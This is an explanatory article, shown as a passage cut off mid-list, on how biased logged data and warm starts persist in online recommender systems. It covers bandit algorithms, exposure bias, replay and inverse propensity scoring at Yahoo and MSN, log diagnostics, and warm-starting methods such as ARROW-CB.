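# How biased starting data carry into live recommender systems, and how to test for it before launch

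## What logged data, warm starts and feedback loops are

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as news articles, advertisements, songs or videos. Most recommenders learn how to choose from records of past recommendations. Each record contains the situation (which user, at what hour, on what device), the item shown, and the user's response, usually a click or no click. These records are called logged data, and the rule or system that chose the items shown is called the logging policy. Engineers use the logs to fit a model that predicts how likely a user is to engage with an item. The recommender then scores the candidate items and ranks the highest-scoring first. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that this strategy is used in everything from shopping carousels to social-media timelines.

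Many companies train a recommender this way before launch and keep updating it afterward. The logged data used for the first training are called bootstrap data (unrelated to the statistical resampling method called the bootstrap). The online phase begins when the recommender starts serving real users and updating from their responses. A recommender has a warm start if it enters this phase with a model already trained on bootstrap data. Skew in the bootstrap data can last long after launch, because the live system mostly collects responses to the items it recommends, and its first recommendations are based on the skewed data.

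### Why companies start from old records

Warm starts are an old practice in advertising. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) describes a search engine's click model that starts from a base period, such as one week of past data, and then trains on live clicks in daily or four-hour batches. The model from one batch makes the predictions for the next. Its designers wanted it to learn from new clicks without losing what it had learned from the base period, so if the design succeeds, it will also preserve that period's distortions.

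Newer systems do the same faster. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender at the streaming service Yandex Music. Engineers trained a large "teacher" model on a year of listening logs, used it to help train the smaller model that serves listeners, and then kept updating the smaller model from live listening. New weights reach production every 10 minutes, and a play or skip takes a median of 45 minutes to affect the model in use. In an A/B test (a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a system), the new system raised the number of active users by 4.53% over the collection of models it replaced.

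Without a warm start, a new system has to guess, and its guesses use up real people's attention. This is the cold-start problem, and it returns whenever a new user or item appears. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem at the gaming platform Roblox, where a recommender picks thumbnail pictures for games. A common default treats an untried item as if it had a 50% chance of success, far above what most items earn. Updates often arrive only every two to eight hours, so the default keeps directing traffic for hours after the evidence against it has come in. The paper's simulation added a poor thumbnail, with a true success rate of 1%, to five others with rates of 5% to 9%. A starting guess calibrated on the current best item collected 9.5% more successes than the default. A 20-day live experiment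 gave a much smaller gain, up to 0.20% on the main measure, along with a 21% relative cut in what the paper calls regretted impressions. The new method had an advantage in the live experiment because the old one also wiped the records of every existing thumbnail whenever a new one arrived.

*Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a warm start for new users rather than new items. Each year's players of a university quiz game arrive with no history, so the recommender started from earlier players' answers and used newcomers' registration details to sort them into likely groups. In a 25-day trial with 713 registered participants, players who got its recommendations improved more than players who got random questions. Because the trial tested the whole system, it cannot isolate the effect of the warm start. The evidence that the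 earlier players' data helped early on comes from the paper's simulations.

*Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) reports that below a certain amount of historical data, a method that learns while it allocates performs better and more consistently than one that uses only the logs.

### Partial feedback, exploration and the contextual bandit

A recommender learns how a user responded to the item it showed, but not how the same user would have responded to the items it left out. This is called partial feedback. In most textbook machine learning, by contrast, every training example includes the right answer.

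The standard mathematical model of the situation is the contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, set it out for news. On each visit the algorithm receives a description of the user and of every article in the pool. It picks one article, using the payoffs from earlier visits. The payoff is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm updates its selection rule with that single observation. The aim is to keep regret small, where regret is the expected number of clicks that a perfect chooser would have collected minus the expected number that the algorithm collects. (This technical regret counts lost clicks. It has nothing to do with the feeling, which comes up below.)

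A greedy algorithm always picks the article with the best estimate. If an article's estimate is wrongly low and it isn't picked, partial feedback provides no new data to correct the estimate. Exploration means deliberately showing options other than the current favourite to learn about them. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, shows a random article on a small fixed share of visits and the favourite on the rest. Methods based on upper confidence bounds add a margin for uncertainty to each article's estimate and show the article with the highest total. Articles with less data get a larger margin. Both approaches show some visitors articles that looked worse, so companies limit exploration.

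A system that uses random choice can also store the propensity, the probability with which it chose the item it showed. Analysts can use propensities to correct for uneven display and estimate from logged data how an undeployed recommender would perform. This method is called off-policy evaluation, and work on Yahoo's and Microsoft's news pages did much to develop it.

### Two articles

Suppose a news site has two articles and all its visitors are alike. Article A has a true click rate of 5%. The earlier system showed it 10,000 times and got 500 clicks, so it estimated the rate correctly. Article B has a true click rate of 8% when it gets a decent place on the page. The earlier system showed it only 50 times, at the foot of the page where few people look, and got 1 click, so it estimated the rate at 2%.

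A greedy learner with this warm start shows A to everyone. A's estimate stays around 5%, B's stays at exactly 2% because the learner gets no new data on B, and the site loses three clicks per hundred visits for as long as the two articles run. Theorists have long known about this kind of failure. The classic example starts from a single sample of each option, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises proofs that greedy learners fail with substantial probability even after many initial samples. In a related proof in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025), misleading warm-up data lock the learner onto a decoy permanently. The main exceptions are problems where the payoff is a linear function of features that change from visit to visit. The two-article site is not one of them because its visitors are identical.

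If the site now shows B in a decent position on 5% of requests, and the learner pools the old and new data, B's expected clicks after n new impressions are 1 + 0.08n out of 50 + n impressions. That ratio exceeds 5% once n exceeds 50, which takes about 1,000 requests.

Suppose instead that the earlier system had shown B 5,000 times at the foot of the page and collected 100 clicks. The estimate is still 2%, but the pooled rate is now (100 + 0.08n) / (5,000 + n), which takes about 5,000 new impressions, or 100,000 requests, to pass 5%. The larger amount of bad data makes the error last a hundred times longer than in the other case, and the site loses roughly 2,850 clicks in that time instead of about 28.

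The general rule is

n = N × (a − b) / (p − a)

where N is the number of biased impressions of B, b the biased estimate, p the true rate of B and a the rate of A. The wait grows in proportion to N. It also grows as B's real advantage shrinks: if B's true rate were 6%, the 5,000 biased impressions would take 15,000 new ones to outweigh, or 300,000 requests. These are averages, and luck will move the crossing either way.

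A better exploration rule helps only with the small log. Suppose the rule shows the item with the highest upper confidence bound, set two standard errors above its estimated rate. With 50 impressions, B's bound is about 6.0% against 5.4% for A, so the rule shows B immediately. With 5,000 impressions, B's bound falls to 2.4% and the rule doesn't show it. The rule treats an estimate as more reliable when it has more data, which is correct for random noise but not for a bias that affects every record.

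One remedy is to limit how much history can count. Lebedeva and colleagues turn old records into a starting belief of fixed strength, regardless of how many records there are. If B's 5,000 impressions counted as 50, the wait would drop back to 1,000 requests. But the cap also discounts good evidence. A's 10,000 sound impressions would count as 50 too, and A's estimate would start to swing with every few clicks.

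*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) counts a model as resistant to exposure bias if uneven display does not affect the ranking it reaches in the long run. In the example, the learner that explores on 5% of requests meets this definition with either log. But the definition covers only the long run, and a news article may well go stale before request number 100,000.

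### Feedback loops

A feedback loop occurs when a system's recommendations shape the data it is next trained on. The greedy learner above is a small example, because its low estimate for B keeps B off the page, so it gets no new data that could raise the estimate.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, separate five kinds by what the decision acts on:

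- In the sampling loop it changes who stays. People whom a speech recogniser serves badly stop using it, and the next training set has fewer of them.
- In the individual loop it changes the person, as when a diet of one kind of political news moves a reader's opinions.
- In the feature loop it changes what the system can observe about someone, such as a credit score after a loan.
- In the outcome loop it changes the result that the system was trying to predict. A lender who expects a default charges more interest, and the higher interest makes a default likelier.
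- In the model loop it decides which examples enter the training data at all. Lenders learn about repayment only from people who got loans.

The model loop comes from retraining a recommender on partial feedback, and it is the loop that carries a biased warm start forward. The other feedback loops can run at the same time, and they would exist even if the recommender's estimates were perfect.

De Pasquale and colleagues hold that the feedback loop intensifies every type of bias they list, while Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or even reduce it. The two-article site supports Pagan and colleagues' view. B's error persists but does not grow under the greedy rule, and the same cycle of showing, recording and updating removes it under the rule that explores. The error would grow only with something more, such as a pool of items whose estimates rise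 because being displayed brings them more clicks.

Few studies have examined what happens over many rounds of retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline, with no model updates. In their own search, they started with 347 papers and found 24 that had tried a remedy over repeated retraining, in simulation or with live users.

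### What a log can get wrong

The standard survey, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), criticizes the field's inconsistent terms and sorts the literature into seven types of bias. De Pasquale and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same list: selection, exposure, position and conformity bias in the data; inductive bias in the model (the assumptions its designers build in); and popularity and representation bias in the results. For a warm start, it is more useful to group the biases by what would correct them.

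Exposure bias, in the broad sense, is the distortion that arises when the logging policy shows some items more often, or in better positions, than others. An item with no clicks may be dull, or nobody may have seen it. *Recommending Dream Jobs in a Biased Real World* (Fawaz, 2019) describes this bias in LinkedIn's job recommender and notes that collecting more samples from the same system does not reduce it. In the eye-tracking studies that Chen and colleagues review, people look at the first few results and rarely at the rest, and they also trust a high rank, so position affects both whether they notice an item and how they judge it. An item that usually appears beside strong competitors also gets fewer clicks than it would beside weaker ones.

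The old system's choices can affect a new model in less obvious ways. Engineers trained one component of the Yandex Music recommender to recognize similar tracks by giving it pairs of tracks. More than nine in ten of those pairs came from sets that the previous recommender had served together, so the new system's similarity estimates depend partly on the old system's recommendations.

A log skewed towards popular items may be accurate, because some songs do appeal to more people. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this natural imbalance from the extra imbalance that a recommender adds by pushing what is already popular. It cites a large field test at a North American retailer, where recommendations raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular ones even more, so overall sales became less diverse. Recommenders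 also usually show popular items to new users they have no data on, which adds to the imbalance.

Users' own prejudices can bias logged data even when the log accurately records what people did. *Automating Automaticity* argues that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, and that an algorithm trained on them learns behaviour that the users themselves may not want. Audits of Facebook in the United States and India are consistent with this. In the News Feed, where people react quickly, white users were less likely to get posts from their Black friends, and Muslim users less likely to get posts from their Hindu friends. The audits detected no such bias in friend suggestions, which people consider for longer. Fawaz lists randomised data collection among the remedies for societal bias. It can help where the disparity came from how the old system displayed items, but not where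 the clicks themselves are prejudiced, because showing every item to everyone equally often would only measure the prejudiced click rates precisely.

Logs also capture clicks easily but usually miss regret and distress. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) treats regret as a comparison people make afterwards between what they got from a session and what they could have had, which the totals that platforms track do not capture. Someone who watches a video to the end out of compulsion adds as much watch time as someone who enjoys it, as participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) complained. On news sites, *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) found that readers click on and spend time with polarising content that makes them less likely to subscribe and more likely to leave.

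Public data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, offer evidence on missing signals because they include presses of the "Do not recommend" and "Report" buttons. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed 56 million views and 7,601 users who had pressed either button at least once in a month. Even in this group, more than 95% flagged at most one video in a hundred. Users watched about the same share of each video's length whether or not they flagged it, and about 8% later received a video they had already flagged. The paper suggests using very short viewing as an early warning of unwanted content, but this fits poorly with its finding on viewing time, since people also skip many videos they never flag.

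### Insensitive and merely irrelevant recommendations

An insensitive recommendation hurts, demeans or offends the person who receives it, even if the system scores it highly. An irrelevant one just doesn't interest them. For example, someone who lives on the tenth floor will ignore an advertisement for lawnmowers, so the log records no click and the system lowers its estimate for that advertisement. Ordinary learning handles irrelevant recommendations reasonably well, as long as the system keeps collecting data.

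The recorded response to an insensitive recommendation can be neutral or even favourable. A person may click on something because it upsets them, or watch it through before reporting it. The learner then raises its estimate of the item's value, and more exploration only makes the wrong estimate more precise. A pre-deployment test, meaning any check on a recommender before it serves the general public, has the same problem if it scores the system by predicted clicks. De Toni and colleagues criticise a related shortcut in research, where many studies take a low star rating as a sign that an item was unwanted or harmful, even though people also give low ratings to films they find dull.

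Whether a recommendation hurts depends on who receives it and when. The introduction to *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) mentions infertile women to whom YouTube kept showing fertility advertisements after they had tried to opt out, though other people would find those advertisements useful. In *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people about recommendations that had made them uncomfortable and identified three causes. The first was behaviour that did not reflect lasting interests. One participant had searched for adult products out of curiosity and then could not get rid of the recommendations. The second was models that lack context, and the third, described by seven participants, was that the platform's interest in engagement conflicted with their own interests. One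 interviewee watched horror videos by day and hated getting them at night, a difference that a log of only the user, the video and the click would not capture.

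## News front pages at Yahoo and MSN

The two-article site could find its better article by showing a randomly chosen one on a small share of requests. Yahoo and Microsoft both did this on front pages with millions of readers, and their researchers developed ways to use the resulting records to test recommenders that had never gone live.

### Yahoo's random traffic

In 2009 the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page was the Today Module. It showed four articles at a time in a row of small pictures and featured one of them above the row, with a large picture and a summary. Human editors refreshed the pool of candidate articles every hour. The recommender had to choose the featured article for each visitor.

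Yahoo used no recommender on part of its traffic, which engineers called the random bucket. There, the site featured an article picked at random from the pool, regardless of who was visiting. Page views were also assigned to the bucket at random, so a reader who refreshed the page might leave it. Li and colleagues, whose 2010 paper set out the contextual bandit for news, took their test data from the random bucket in May 2009. Each record gave the article, the features of the visitor and the article, and whether the visitor clicked. They counted only clicks on the featured article, because clicks on articles in the row would also have depended on their position.

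Random logging of this kind removes exposure bias within the pool, because every candidate gets the same chance at the same position. It does not correct for bias in how editors chose the pool, because articles they passed over never enter the data.

### LinUCB

The main algorithm in the 2010 test was LinUCB, which applies upper confidence bounds to visitors who differ from one another. On each visit it takes four steps:

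1. It describes the visitor with a short list of numbers, x. Yahoo's version used six: five for how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and a constant.
2. For each article it predicts the click rate as a weighted sum, θ·x. It fits the weights θ to that article's own records by ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the weights near zero when data are few.
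3. It adds a margin for uncertainty, α√(xᵀA⁻¹x). The matrix A accumulates the features of everyone who has seen the article, and α sets how strongly the algorithm explores.
4. It shows the article with the highest total, then updates that article's θ and A with the response.

If the constant were the only feature, an article with c clicks in n displays would score c/(n+1) + α/√(n+1), and the second term, the margin, would shrink as n grew. With real features, the margin shrinks mainly for the kinds of visitor who have already seen the article and stays wide for everyone else. A hybrid version adds weights that all articles share, so clicks on one article also improve the estimates for others.

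### Replay

A log holds the response to the article that the site displayed, and LinUCB would often have picked a different one. Researchers commonly got around this by building a simulator of users, but then the test inherits whatever the simulator gets wrong. Li and colleagues used the random records directly, with a method now known as replay:

1. Start the algorithm with an empty history.
2. Take the next record from the random bucket. Give the algorithm the visitor's features and the list of candidates, and hide the rest.
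3. Let the algorithm pick an article.
4. If its pick matches the article that the site displayed, reveal the response, count it, and let the algorithm learn from it.
5. If the pick does not match, discard the record. The algorithm learns nothing from it.
6. At the end, divide the clicks by the number of matching records.

With K candidates and a uniformly random log, each record matches with probability 1/K, regardless of who the visitor is, what the algorithm has learned so far or whether the visitor would have clicked. The matching records are therefore a fair sample of visits. Li and colleagues proved that any given history is as likely under replay as in live operation, provided that visits are independent and identically distributed. If the log had come from a greedy recommender, replay would have scored the new algorithm only where it agreed with the old one.

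Replay needs a lot of data because it keeps only about one record in K, where K is the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a log of 40 million events leaves about 2 million.

### What the Yahoo test found

Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million events from 1 May, then ran it once on the events of 3 to 9 May. The data contained more than 33 million events according to the paper's abstract and about 36 million according to its main text. Yahoo planned to let an algorithm explore on a small share of traffic and, on the rest, show the article it currently estimated to be best. On the larger share, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy bandit that did not use information about the visitor.

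Most of this gain came from using information about the visitor, since an epsilon-greedy algorithm with the same six features gained 10.8%. LinUCB's better exploration rule mattered more on the traffic set aside for exploring, where LinUCB beat the context-free bandit by 24.2% and contextual epsilon-greedy did 1.2% worse than that bandit. The rule also mattered when data were scarce. With 1% of the events available for learning, contextual epsilon-greedy gained 2.3%, LinUCB 12%, and the hybrid LinUCB 20.1%. A site with a large pool and modest traffic is in roughly that position.

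Li and colleagues also tried a warm start. They trained a model of readers' tastes on random traffic from September 2008 and used it to adjust the click estimates in May 2009. On the tuning day, the warm-started algorithms beat a rule that knew every article's average click rate in advance, but they were less stable than the algorithms that learned tastes live, and the researchers left them out of the main test. They remarked that an upper-confidence rule has trouble correcting the bias that a warm start introduces. The same problem appeared on the two-article site with the larger log, where the cause was exposure bias. Exposure bias can't explain the problem at Yahoo, because the older data were random too. The eight months between the two data sets are a more likely cause.

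### Replay against live traffic

Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, compared click rates from replay with those on the live page. For ten days in November 2009, one group of Yahoo users saw whichever article a live algorithm rated best, and the ratings were updated every five minutes. The researchers replayed this sequence of winning articles on about 40 million random events from the same ten days. The click rates from replay were very close to the live ones, article by article and day by day. Because live users kept seeing the same winner, which may have made them less likely to click, the researchers had to count consecutive views of one article as a single view.

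Algorithms that learn as they go were harder to check. Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page for a set time, and the logs did not record when. Replay therefore could not reproduce the live click rates, so the researchers asked whether it was off by the same factor for every algorithm. They compared a bandit that served everyone the most popular article with one that did so within 18 age and gender groups. Over 16 days, the two algorithms' replay-to-live click-rate ratios rose and fell together, with a fitted slope of 1.019. When a fully personalised model replaced the grouped one, over 18 days in 2010, the slope was 1.113.

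The paper concludes that replay preserves the ranking of algorithms. But judging by the 1.113, replay's error can differ by about a tenth between a simple and a personalised model. That is nearly as large as the 12.5% gain that LinUCB showed in replay, so a narrow win in replay still needs a live trial.

Each replay also tests an algorithm on only one possible history, and the result can depend on the first few visitors. The 2011 paper gives an extreme case with one article that everyone clicks and another that nobody does. The algorithm picks an article based on a random feature of its first visitor and shows that article to everyone afterward. Its average payoff is 0.5, but each replay returns 1 or 0, however long the log is. Results for real algorithms varied much less. Across 100 replays, each on a random half of more than 4 million visits, the standard deviation was 2.4% of the mean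 for epsilon-greedy and under 1.5% for the two upper-confidence algorithms.

### MSN and the Decision Service

Microsoft turned the same ideas into a general product, the Decision Service. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a loop of four parts called explore, log, learn and deploy. ("Technical debt" is the extra work that programming shortcuts cause later.) The explore part runs on the website's servers and chooses an article by a partly random rule. The log part stores the choice and later attaches the response. The learn part updates the model from the completed records, and the deploy part sends the new model back to the servers. Each completed record (x, a, r, p) contains the context, the action taken, the reward and the propensity.

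On the MSN home page, editors selected and ranked the candidate articles, typically tens of them, and the service reordered them for each visitor. The context included age, location and the topics of previously clicked stories for logged-in users, but only location for everyone else. The service showed a random article on 33% of requests, recorded no click if none came within 10 minutes, and issued a new model every 5 minutes.

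In a two-week A/B test, clicks on an area of the page called the Slate were more than 25% higher than with the editors' ordering. On the Panel, which had ten times the traffic, they were 5.3% higher. The editors' ordering was a strong baseline, since it had beaten MSN's earlier attempts at machine learning. Sessions per user and session length held steady or rose, so the extra clicks did not appear to reduce return visits. MSN made the service its default for logged-in users in early 2016, and Agarwal and Langford, writing on Microsoft's research blog, put the gain in clicks at 26%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Yahoo's 12.5%, which was measured against another learning algorithm.

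The editors also made it practical to explore on a third of requests, a large share, because they had already approved every article that could be picked at random. A site that explores over everything its users upload has no such protection, so the MSN results are weak evidence of how random display would work there.

MSN's data also show how quickly a news model becomes outdated. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on one day's records and then stopped updating it. On the second day, its click rate was 73% of that of a model trained on that day, and on the third day it was 46%. The service therefore resets its learning rate daily, so that new records can change the model as easily as they did the day before. Like the cap on history in the two-article example, this limits the influence of old records. MSN had enough traffic to relearn quickly. In a rerun of one day's data, the model overtook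 the editors' ordering after 65,000 interactions, about a minute's traffic at 1,000 requests a second. The publisher Complex, which used the same service, had about 35,000 events a day and would have needed almost two days to collect 65,000.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Replay in its simple form needs a log in which every article had the same chance. MSN's favourite article got more than two-thirds of the displays and the rest shared the remainder. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by counting each reward 1/p times. The estimated reward per visit of a new rule π, from N records, is

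V(π) = (1/N) × Σ [π(x) = a] × r / p

where the bracket equals 1 if the new rule would have made the logged choice in that context and 0 if not. If a site shows an article with probability 0.1, each record of it stands for ten visits on which the site could have shown it.

Suppose again that articles A and B have true click rates of 5% and 8%, and that a site shows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. In 1,000 visits, it shows A 900 times and gets 45 clicks, and shows B 100 times and gets 8 clicks. The estimate for the rule "always A" is (45 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.05, and for "always B" it is (8 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.08. Both match the true click rates, although the site never ran either rule. Without the division by p, the estimate for "always B" would have been 0.008.

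The correction makes the estimates less precise. The standard error of B's estimate is about 0.028, so 1,000 visits are too few to reliably distinguish an article with an 8% click rate from one with 5%. The error grows as the smallest propensity shrinks. With 20 candidates and 33% exploration, a non-favourite article has a propensity of about 0.0165, so each click on it counts about 60 times.

Engineers can use a single log to evaluate any number of rules, including rules nobody had thought of when the site collected it, whereas an A/B test needs fresh traffic for each rule. Agarwal and colleagues show that the error of the estimates grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, and cite a calculation that the data 21 A/B tests would use is enough to evaluate a billion rules. The Decision Service computes these estimates while it runs, so engineers can compare the live model with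 a safe alternative from minute to minute.

### Faults in the records

The formula is only as good as the logged x, a, r and p, and Agarwal and colleagues list the ways they had seen these go wrong:

- The older recommenders that the service replaced never explored, so partial feedback left gaps in their logs.
- MSN's editors sometimes lock an article in place, for instance during breaking news. A typical logging system records the locked article as though the recommender had chosen it.
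- Other programs keep updating features such as a reader's browsing history, so the values that the learner reads later differ from those behind the original decision.
- Clicks on clickbait arrive quickly. A learner that updates on each click as it comes in will favour clickbait for a while over articles whose clicks take longer.

The service handles the locks and the changing features by storing x, a and p at the moment of decision. It handles fast clicks by waiting a fixed 10 minutes, which gives every article the same time to get a response.

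To measure the damage, the researchers added faults to MSN's records, trained a model on them, and compared the performance estimated from the faulty records with the model's performance on clean test data. With correct records, the two figures differed by less than 5%.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | Gap between predicted and tested performance |
|---|---|---|
| Some clicks arrive early | Moved up the clicks of the two most popular articles | 1.3 times |
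| Override recorded as the system's choice | Replaced 10% of the logged choices | 3.0 times |
| The choice leaks into the features | Added a feature marking the chosen article | 8.7 times |
| Feature changes after the decision | Reset 20% of browsing histories to a default | 1.2 times |
| Feature missing at decision time | Removed users' demographic data | 2.4 times |

Suppose the editors in the worked example override the system and lock B in place for 50 more visits, which bring 4 clicks, while the software still logs B's usual propensity of 0.1. B's click rate is still 8%, with 12 clicks in 150 displays, but the estimate for "always B" rises to (12 / 0.1) / 1,050 = 0.114. The locked displays were certain to happen, so their propensity was 1, and logging them that way gives (8 / 0.1 + 4 / 1) / 1,050 = 0.08 again. At this sample size, the error is barely more than one standard error and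 would look like chance. With a log a hundred times larger, the error would stay the same but the standard error would shrink to a tenth, so the analyst would become confident in the wrong number.

A warm start caused one of the faults at MSN. Engineers had initialised a model from another model whose training data covered too narrow a range. This triggered a bug in the learning software that limited the new model's predictions to a range that did not fit the real rewards. The team found the cause only after it could reproduce the whole live run offline, decision by decision.

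### Checking a log before trusting it

The importance weight is the new rule's probability of making a choice divided by the logged propensity of that choice. Its average over a sound log should be close to 1 for any new rule. London and Joachims (2022) build tests on this fact in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*. In the example with the locked displays, the average weight for "always B" is (150 / 0.1) / 1,050 = 1.43, about four standard errors above 1. The check therefore detects a fault that the click estimate alone would have missed, and it requires the logged propensities but no access to the old system.

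London and Joachims, who work at Amazon Music, propose two versions of the check. The first computes the average weight for a rule that picks uniformly at random, which comes out below 1 when the old system never showed some options in some contexts. The second repeats the check for each option, using a rule that always picks that option. It is meant for cases where a later filter has removed some of the system's choices, such as an age filter that blocks adult content for minors. In simulations with ten options and 100,000 records, both versions almost always detected the problem when the rarest option was missing from a tenth of the records, but began to miss it below that level. The option-by-option version was more sensitive but raised more false alarms as the number of options grew, which is a drawback for a large catalogue.

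The weights also show when the log lacks data on new items. Suppose the site wants to evaluate a rule that shows A on 70% of visits and a newly published article C on 30%. The log has no records of C, so the estimate includes only A's share, 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, whatever C's click rate is. The average weight, 0.7, is the share of the new rule's choices that the log covers. To estimate the rest, the site has to show C to readers or predict its click rate from similar articles, and the prediction may carry the old system's bias.

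The average-weight check can miss hidden causes. Suppose editors show B on 100 of 1,000 visits, all during a big news event when readers click on everything twice as often, and B gets 16 clicks. The log has no propensities, so an analyst uses B's overall share of displays, 0.1. The average weight is then exactly 1, but the estimate for "always B" is 0.16, twice the true rate. Randomised logging prevents this because random choices don't depend on the news. Editors' choices may depend on it, and adding recorded features such as the hour helps only if they capture what the editors were reacting to.

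London and Joachims describe another way the estimate can mislead, when engineers train a rule to maximise it and then evaluate the rule on the same log. A flexible enough model can memorise which records ended well, repeat those choices and avoid the others. Its score then rises without its recommendations improving, and its weights can look wrong even though the log is sound.

Another limit is that the contextual-bandit model assumes, as Agarwal and Langford note, that what a system shows now does not influence what it observes next. Feedback loops break this assumption. If using one rule for a month would change readers' tastes, reweighting individual visits logged under another rule cannot estimate the result.

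### Choosing what to log

In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) work out which logging policy gives inverse propensity scoring the smallest error. If a system's designers know neither the click rates nor which recommender they will test, they minimise the worst-case error by giving every option an equal chance, as Yahoo did. If they know both, they minimise the error by showing each option with a probability proportional to the tested recommender's probability of choosing it times the square root of its click rate.

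In the paper's example, a platform has one item that users stream 90% of the times they see it and another that they stream 10% of the time. The log should show the popular item on about 96% of visits to test a recommender that picks it on 90%, and on 25% of visits to test one that picks it on only 10%. A log designed this way estimates the recommender's value at least as precisely as running the recommender itself, and users get recommendations at least as good while the data are collected.

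In a simulation with 10,000 options, 1,000 records from a log that concentrated on the ten most promising options gave as accurate an evaluation as 100,000 uniformly random records. But this approach requires advance estimates of the click rates, which a company usually takes from its old logs. Noise in these estimates makes the evaluation less precise, so Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling each estimate towards the average across options.

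Biased estimates do limited harm as long as every option keeps some chance of being shown. Suppose a designer at the two-article site wants to evaluate a recommender that shows A and B equally often. By the paper's formula, the log should include B on 56% of visits. A designer who trusts the old, biased estimate of 2% for B would include it on only 39%. The evaluation would still be correct on average but would need about 13% more visits for the same precision. If the designer instead logs only the options with the highest estimates, one of the practical shortcuts studied in the paper, B may drop out altogether, and its value then can't be estimated from the log, however many visits are recorded.

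### Apprentice mode

Microsoft later sold a similar service to other companies as Azure Personalizer. It ran on Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source learning software that the Decision Service had also used, according to Taymanov's *Real World RL with Vowpal Wabbit and Azure Personalizer*. Microsoft closed Personalizer to new deployments on 20 September 2023 and set its retirement for 1 October 2026. Microsoft directs customers to an open-source replacement called learning-loop.

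Customers could warm-start Personalizer without showing items at random. In apprentice mode, the customer's existing system kept making every decision while the new model learned to imitate it. Microsoft advised switching to online mode, where the model made the decisions and explored, once it matched the existing system 60% to 80% of the time. Companies could also train the model on past records, and Microsoft estimated that about 50,000 events would be enough to reach that level. Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions* describes a match rate stuck below 60% as a sign of missing features or faulty reward reporting.

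Apprentice mode was therefore useful for checking, at no risk to users, whether features and rewards were arriving properly. It could not show whether the new model would do better than the old system, because the model learned only from rewards for the old system's choices. Microsoft stated that the model's performance could never exceed the old system's in this mode. Microsoft also warned that imitation might fail on news sites where editors pick the lead story, as they do on MSN's front page, because the editors' reasons may not appear in any recorded feature.

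Personalizer did handle one of the Decision Service's logging problems. Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology* describes "inactive events", which let a site request a recommendation before knowing whether the user will see it, then discard the record if the user doesn't. Without this option, every recommendation that never reached the screen would have counted as ignored.

On the two-article site, an apprentice would learn to show A every time. It would match the old system perfectly and pass the 60% to 80% threshold, but it would learn nothing about B. That may still be a better start than 5,000 misleading records of B, because the first random displays in online mode would not have to outweigh false data. But the site would keep losing clicks until those displays began.

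## Experiments that start an online learner from biased data

A company that fully trusts an old log can end up like the two-article site, where misleading records kept the better article off the page. But if the records are sound and the company discards them, it will explore more than it needed to. Several groups of researchers have looked for learners that avoid both problems.

### How a warm start hides the best option

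*Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) begins with a small example of the failure. A learner chooses between two options with fixed losses, where lower is better. In the warm-start data, option 1 has a loss of 0.5 and option 2 has a slightly higher loss of 0.5 + Δ/2. In live use, option 2's loss is slightly lower, at 0.5 − Δ/2. If the learner treats about 1/Δ³ warm-start examples like live ones and then follows an upper-confidence rule, it does not try option 2 for roughly e^(1/Δ) rounds.

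The exponential comes from the margin for uncertainty. With n records of an option, the margin is roughly √(log t / n), where t counts rounds, so an option that the learner neglects becomes more attractive very slowly. The learner tries option 2 when that option's margin reaches about Δ, which happens when log t reaches nΔ². With n = 1/Δ³, nΔ² equals 1/Δ, so the delay is about e^(1/Δ) rounds. Ignoring constants, if Δ is 0.1, then 1,000 misleading examples keep the learner from trying the better option for about 22,000 rounds. If Δ is 0.05, 8,000 examples do so for about 485 million rounds.

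ARROW-CB, the remedy Zhang and colleagues proposed, uses live responses to decide how much the old data should count. It keeps eight candidate weightings, from old data only to live data only. In each round it fits a model under every weighting, scores all eight on the live responses, and uses the best-scoring one to make the next choice. It also shows a random option on a small share of rounds, 1.25% in most of the experiments. Zhang and colleagues proved that this learner never does much worse than one with no warm start, and that the loss from searching grows only with the logarithm of the number of weightings.

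They tested it on 524 classification datasets, which they turned into bandit problems by letting the learner pick a label and see only whether that label was right. They corrupted the warm-start labels by replacing them with random labels, shifting each label to the next one in the list, or replacing them with the most common label, which resembles a popularity bias. They applied each corruption to 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples.

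- With clean warm-start data, the best method was to train on them once and never explore.
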